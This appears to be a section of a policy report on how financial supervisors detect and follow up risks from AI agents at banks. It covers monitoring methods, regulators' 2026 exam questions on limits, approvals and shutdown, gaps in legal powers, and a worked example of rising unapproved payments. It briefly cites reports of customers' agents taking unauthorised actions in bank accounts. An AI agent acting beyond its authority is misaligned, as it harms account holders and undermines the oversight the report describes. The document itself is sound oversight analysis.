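The researcher should also start with uses that became common and check whether a public tool came before each one. This would reveal uses that had no public warning sign, such as agents that banks built entirely in-house.

Matching two growth curves does not establish a lead time. If payment servers and agent payments both double every three months, the curves fit equally well with a delay of three, six or nine months, because each shift only changes the scale. The researcher needs to find moments when server growth speeds up or stalls, and check whether payments later do the same. Breaks in either series can spoil this test. *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media*, which tested whether posts on the Chinese site Weibo could predict COVID-19 cases, reviewed seven editions of the official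 diagnostic criteria and controlled for the one that caused a jump. A test of published tools would need a similar record of when new defaults, models and classifiers were introduced.

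## Following up a signal

An alarm tells a supervisor that a number has moved, but not why. The follow-up should start with the explanations that are cheapest to check and become more intrusive only if the rise survives:

1. *Check the data.* Look for a new classifier, a changed default, a burst of tests or one very active customer.
2. *Find a second source* that would not share the first one's errors, such as payment records to compare with tool downloads.
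3. *Interview* a few firms or tool developers about what changed.
4. *Request usage data* to answer whatever the interviews leave open.
5. *Examine particular deployments*, including their settings, logs and approvals.
6. *Decide whether controls are needed*, and record the reasons either way.

The supervisor should skip ahead when waiting could cause irreversible harm. If a bank's agent is sending money to the wrong accounts, the bank should stop the agent before looking for the cause.

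It helps to agree on the follow-up steps before the first alarm. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) point out in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions.

### Which method answers which question

Stein compares four ways of monitoring agents in an appendix to the study of 177,000 tools. The table arranges them by the question each is best suited to answer.

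| Question | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Can agents now do something new? | Monitoring public tools | Says little about who uses them, and misses private tools |
| Which companies offer or plan it? | Automatically collecting news, job advertisements and company websites (web scraping) | Announcements often lack detail |
| How often do agents do it, and for which kinds of customer? | Usage data from providers | Needs access to private data, and providers probably don't monitor the highest-stakes uses |
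| What does a particular bank let its agents do? | Interviews and surveys | Take a lot of staff time and come late |

Stein notes that surveys and interviews had not yet detected agents' cryptocurrency wallets. But this delay mostly affects regular surveys, and a supervisor that already has a signal can phone a bank the same day.

Stein recommends only one of the four methods, usage data, for both early scanning and in-depth analysis. Interviewing banks first still makes sense, because they can tell the supervisor which provider to ask and which product the rise comes from.

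### What regulators asked banks in 2026

American regulators publicly followed part of this sequence. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that by June they had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations. By October, according to Khaleej Times, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, were asking specifically about agents. The last column of the table below lists possible evidence for testing a bank's answers.

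| Topic | What the regulators asked | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | What restricts the agents and stops them exceeding their authority? | Current settings and a log of refused actions |
| Approval | Who monitors and approves actions, and do people remain involved in key decisions? | Approval times and the share of proposals that reviewers rejected |
| Audit trail | Can the bank trace what an agent decided? | A full reconstruction of one payment that the examiner picks |
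| Shutdown | How would the bank switch an autonomous system off? | The date and result of the last practice shutdown |

The regulators also asked whether banks used Chinese-developed technology and whether agents identified, prioritised and responded to cyber threats. Some questions were written and others verbal, and they went to banks of all sizes.

European supervisors concentrated on recovery. In July, the European Central Bank gave lenders until the end of October to produce plans against AI-enabled cyber threats, including better backups. British supervisors encouraged the largest banks to consider "bare metal" recovery, a separate system that can take over if the main one is compromised. A recovery plan limits the damage from an attack whether or not an agent carried it out, but supervisors can learn little from it about how a bank uses agents. Supervisors also asked euro-zone banks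 to map their use of AI, including at their suppliers, and to make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. This request is more useful for monitoring. Sources cited by Khaleej Times said that some firms still had significant gaps.

The American questions soon became more systematic. On 4 November, the OCC published a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the US government's current term for AI. It covers agents that the agencies had left out of their revised guidance on model risk in April. A summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), says that the framework bases risk on consequences and autonomy, not on technical sophistication alone. According to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), the framework puts payment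 bots that act on their own in the highest of four risk levels and does not count a reviewer who just clicks "approve" as real oversight.

The framework also covers what happens after something goes wrong. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists records that are good enough to reconstruct an agent's significant actions, and procedures for suspending a system or reversing what it did. But the framework creates no new requirements, so an examiner who finds poor records must still show that they breach an existing rule or make the bank's operations unsafe.

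State regulators had acted earlier. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for the agencies that supervise about 79% of American banks published questions, document lists and risk tiers in September. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* adds that a firm reporting no AI use may still have to show its software inventory and recent changes to its platforms. This is a sensible check because a supplier can add an agent in a routine update without anyone at the bank noticing.

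### Who can demand what

A supervisor can follow up a signal only if someone is required to answer its questions. The main bodies have different powers, and each lacks something.

| Body | What it can demand | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Financial supervisor | Records from the firms it oversees, and changes to unsafe practices | Direct access to most model providers' records |
| European Commission | Documents and information from providers of general-purpose models, to check that they comply with the EU's AI Act | The records of banks that use the models |
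| AI institutes in Britain and the United States | Only what developers have agreed to share | Power to insist |
| Model provider | That customers follow its terms of use, or lose access | The bank's internal records, and any authority over the bank |

The AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and ask its provider to restrict or withdraw it. Restricting or withdrawing a model would affect all its customers, so this power is poorly suited to a problem with a few banks' settings. The Commission might also struggle to justify requesting the number of payments that banks' agents make, which is weak evidence of whether the provider complies with the Act. The Act's duties to monitor systems in use and report serious incidents apply to "high-risk" systems, which could include an agent that decides who gets a loan but probably not one that pays a bank's suppliers.

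As a result, often nobody has both the data and the authority to act on it. A provider might see unapproved payments rising at twenty banks but be unable to order them to restore approvals. The banks' supervisor might have that power but not know about the rise. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act narrows this gap by letting authorities request information from technology suppliers they have designated as critical to finance, but it doesn't cover other suppliers.

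The gap is wider when a bank buys software that runs on another company's model. Greenberg Traurig notes that the bank may have no contract with the model's provider and no view of what it does, yet remains accountable if the system fails. In PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations*, the law firm Polsinelli recommends that banks negotiate contracts that include audit rights, notice of important changes and cooperation with investigations. A small bank may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, so a supervisor could publish a standard clause for all banks to use.

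An open-weight model that a supervised bank runs on its own computers is relatively easy to investigate, because the bank has all the records and must answer to its supervisor. Investigators may be unable to observe the same model when a criminal uses it, or when a retailer uses it to defend its network.

Supervisors may also have the authority to act but be reluctant to use it. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked federal regulators in October to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to formally criticise banks.

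### Joining up the records

Stein and two co-authors proposed in 2024 that governments link three kinds of information that different companies hold, and connect them to specific measures for reducing risk. The company hosting a model usually knows which firms and industries use it. The developer of an application built on the model knows how people use that application. The harm that follows appears in incident reports and surveys of the people affected.

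For the payment agent, the host could report how much financial firms use the model, the software company could report how often its agents pay without approval, and banks could report misdirected payments. If misdirected payments doubled while payments without approval stayed the same, the supervisor would look for a fault in the model or software. If both doubled, increased use would be a more likely explanation.

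The proposal lists figures that governments could request, including use by industry and region, the amount of tool use, and how many minutes a month a model is unavailable. It suggests starting with voluntary requests and using legal powers for information essential to safety. Britain's Office for National Statistics already does both. It receives aggregated data from payment companies and can compel businesses to answer surveys. Voluntary requests are quicker to set up, but the companies that cooperate may not be typical.

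The evidence that this would work comes from other industries. The US Food and Drug Administration combines data on whole populations with individual doctors' observations, and can add a warning to a drug or remove it from the market. Accident investigations have sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries. Agents are harder to track than drugs because a supplier can change an agent overnight, so the figures would have to include the version in use.

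Governments have since built parts of this system, mostly the parts that involve banks. Britain's AI Security Institute and the Bank of England have tried out the monitor of public tools, and American examiners now have standard questions. The OCC (2026) said in April that the US agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of agents. But the FSB found in 2025 that most reporting on AI by financial firms was still voluntary, and that just over half of the supervisors that collected such data published any totals. None of these measures gives a supervisor regular usage data from model providers, which was the most important part of the 2024 proposal.

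### Objections to collecting more data

**Commercial confidentiality.** Usage figures broken down by industry can show competitors where to find customers. A supervisor can reduce this problem by publishing only totals, after a delay. But Stein and colleagues warn that where governments promised full confidentiality for the monitoring of products on the market, commercial interests sometimes conflicted with public safety. They also suggest that publishing some of the data could encourage competition.

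People type personal information into AI systems, and a government that could read their conversations could misuse that information. A provider can answer most early questions with counts, and researchers can ask users to donate their data. When a supervisor needs individual records, it should get them from the bank it is examining rather than ask a provider to search everyone's conversations. This protects most users, but it doesn't work for payments made by customers' own agents, where a supervisor may have to accept a less precise answer.

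A questionnaire can burden small firms disproportionately, because a bank with one agent may need as long to understand it as a bank with a hundred. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC tells examiners to adapt their work to a community bank's size and to how consequential and autonomous its AI is. A supervisor could also have each software supplier answer the technical questions once for all its customers. But the supervisor should check some of the answers, because monitoring paid for by industry can be of low quality without the right incentives, as Stein and colleagues note.

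The hardest objection to answer is that some developers may keep their payment tools private if they know a regulator counts public ones. Supervised banks gain little by hiding tools because they must still answer the regulator's direct questions, but criminals and unregulated firms don't have to. The regulator can keep its exact alarm levels secret and watch for a fall in public tools while banks report rising use. It should still publish its methods so that outsiders can check the indicator for mistakes.

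### From alarm to decision: a rise in unapproved payments

Suppose a provider's monthly sample shows that banks' agents are making more payments without approval, which triggers an alarm on the supervisor's chart. The provider runs its old and new classifiers on the same calls, removes test calls and checks whether one customer explains the rise. In this example, the rise remains after these checks. If it had disappeared, the supervisor would have recorded the cause and taken no action.

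The supervisor next looks at the quarterly returns of its 60 banks. Four have agents that can make payments without approval, and the number of these payments rose 67% in a quarter, from 4,900 to 8,200. The returns don't cover customers' own agents. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* mentions reports of such agents taking unauthorised actions in people's bank accounts, so the supervisor also checks customer complaints and finds no increase. It then interviews the four banks.

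| Bank | Unapproved payments, previous and latest quarter | What the bank says | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,800 → 2,900 | It received more invoices | No action |
| B | 1,000 → 3,100 | A software update changed the approval limit | Restriction |
| C | 600 → 1,700 | It isn't sure who approved the payments | Data request |
| D | 500 → 500 | Nothing changed | No action |

Bank A's explanation fits its small increase, but the supervisor asks for evidence because the bank makes so many of these payments. The bank has compared 300 randomly chosen payments with their invoices and found no errors, which suggests an error rate below about 1%. Last month it also switched the agent off for an afternoon and had staff pay the invoices by hand. The supervisor closes the case on this evidence.

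Bank C's logs show the payments but not the approvals, which staff may have given in another system. The supervisor gives the bank two weeks to find the approval records for 200 randomly chosen payments. The bank can also authorise its model provider to release the tool calls from the bank's account, so the provider doesn't have to disclose anything about other customers. If the bank still can't show who approved the payments, the supervisor should treat them as unapproved and require approval for new ones until the bank fixes its logs.

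At Bank B, the update raised the limit on what the agent can pay without approval from £200 to £1,000, and nobody at the bank noticed. No payment has gone wrong, but the bank never decided to take the extra risk. The supervisor requires the bank to restore the £200 limit and set a daily maximum for payments made without approval. The bank can raise the limit again once it has tested the agent with larger payments and shown that staff catch mistakes planted as a test.

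Banning the agent's payment tool would be a worse choice, because staff might instead give the agent a browser and a bank login, which would be harder to restrict. Stein suggests that regulators could require a person to authenticate large transfers, whichever tool the agent uses.

The supervisor then searches the banks' outsourcing registers for Bank B's software supplier and finds nine other banks that use it. Their agents still ask for approval, but only because the update hasn't reached them yet. The supervisor tells the banks which setting to check before they install it.
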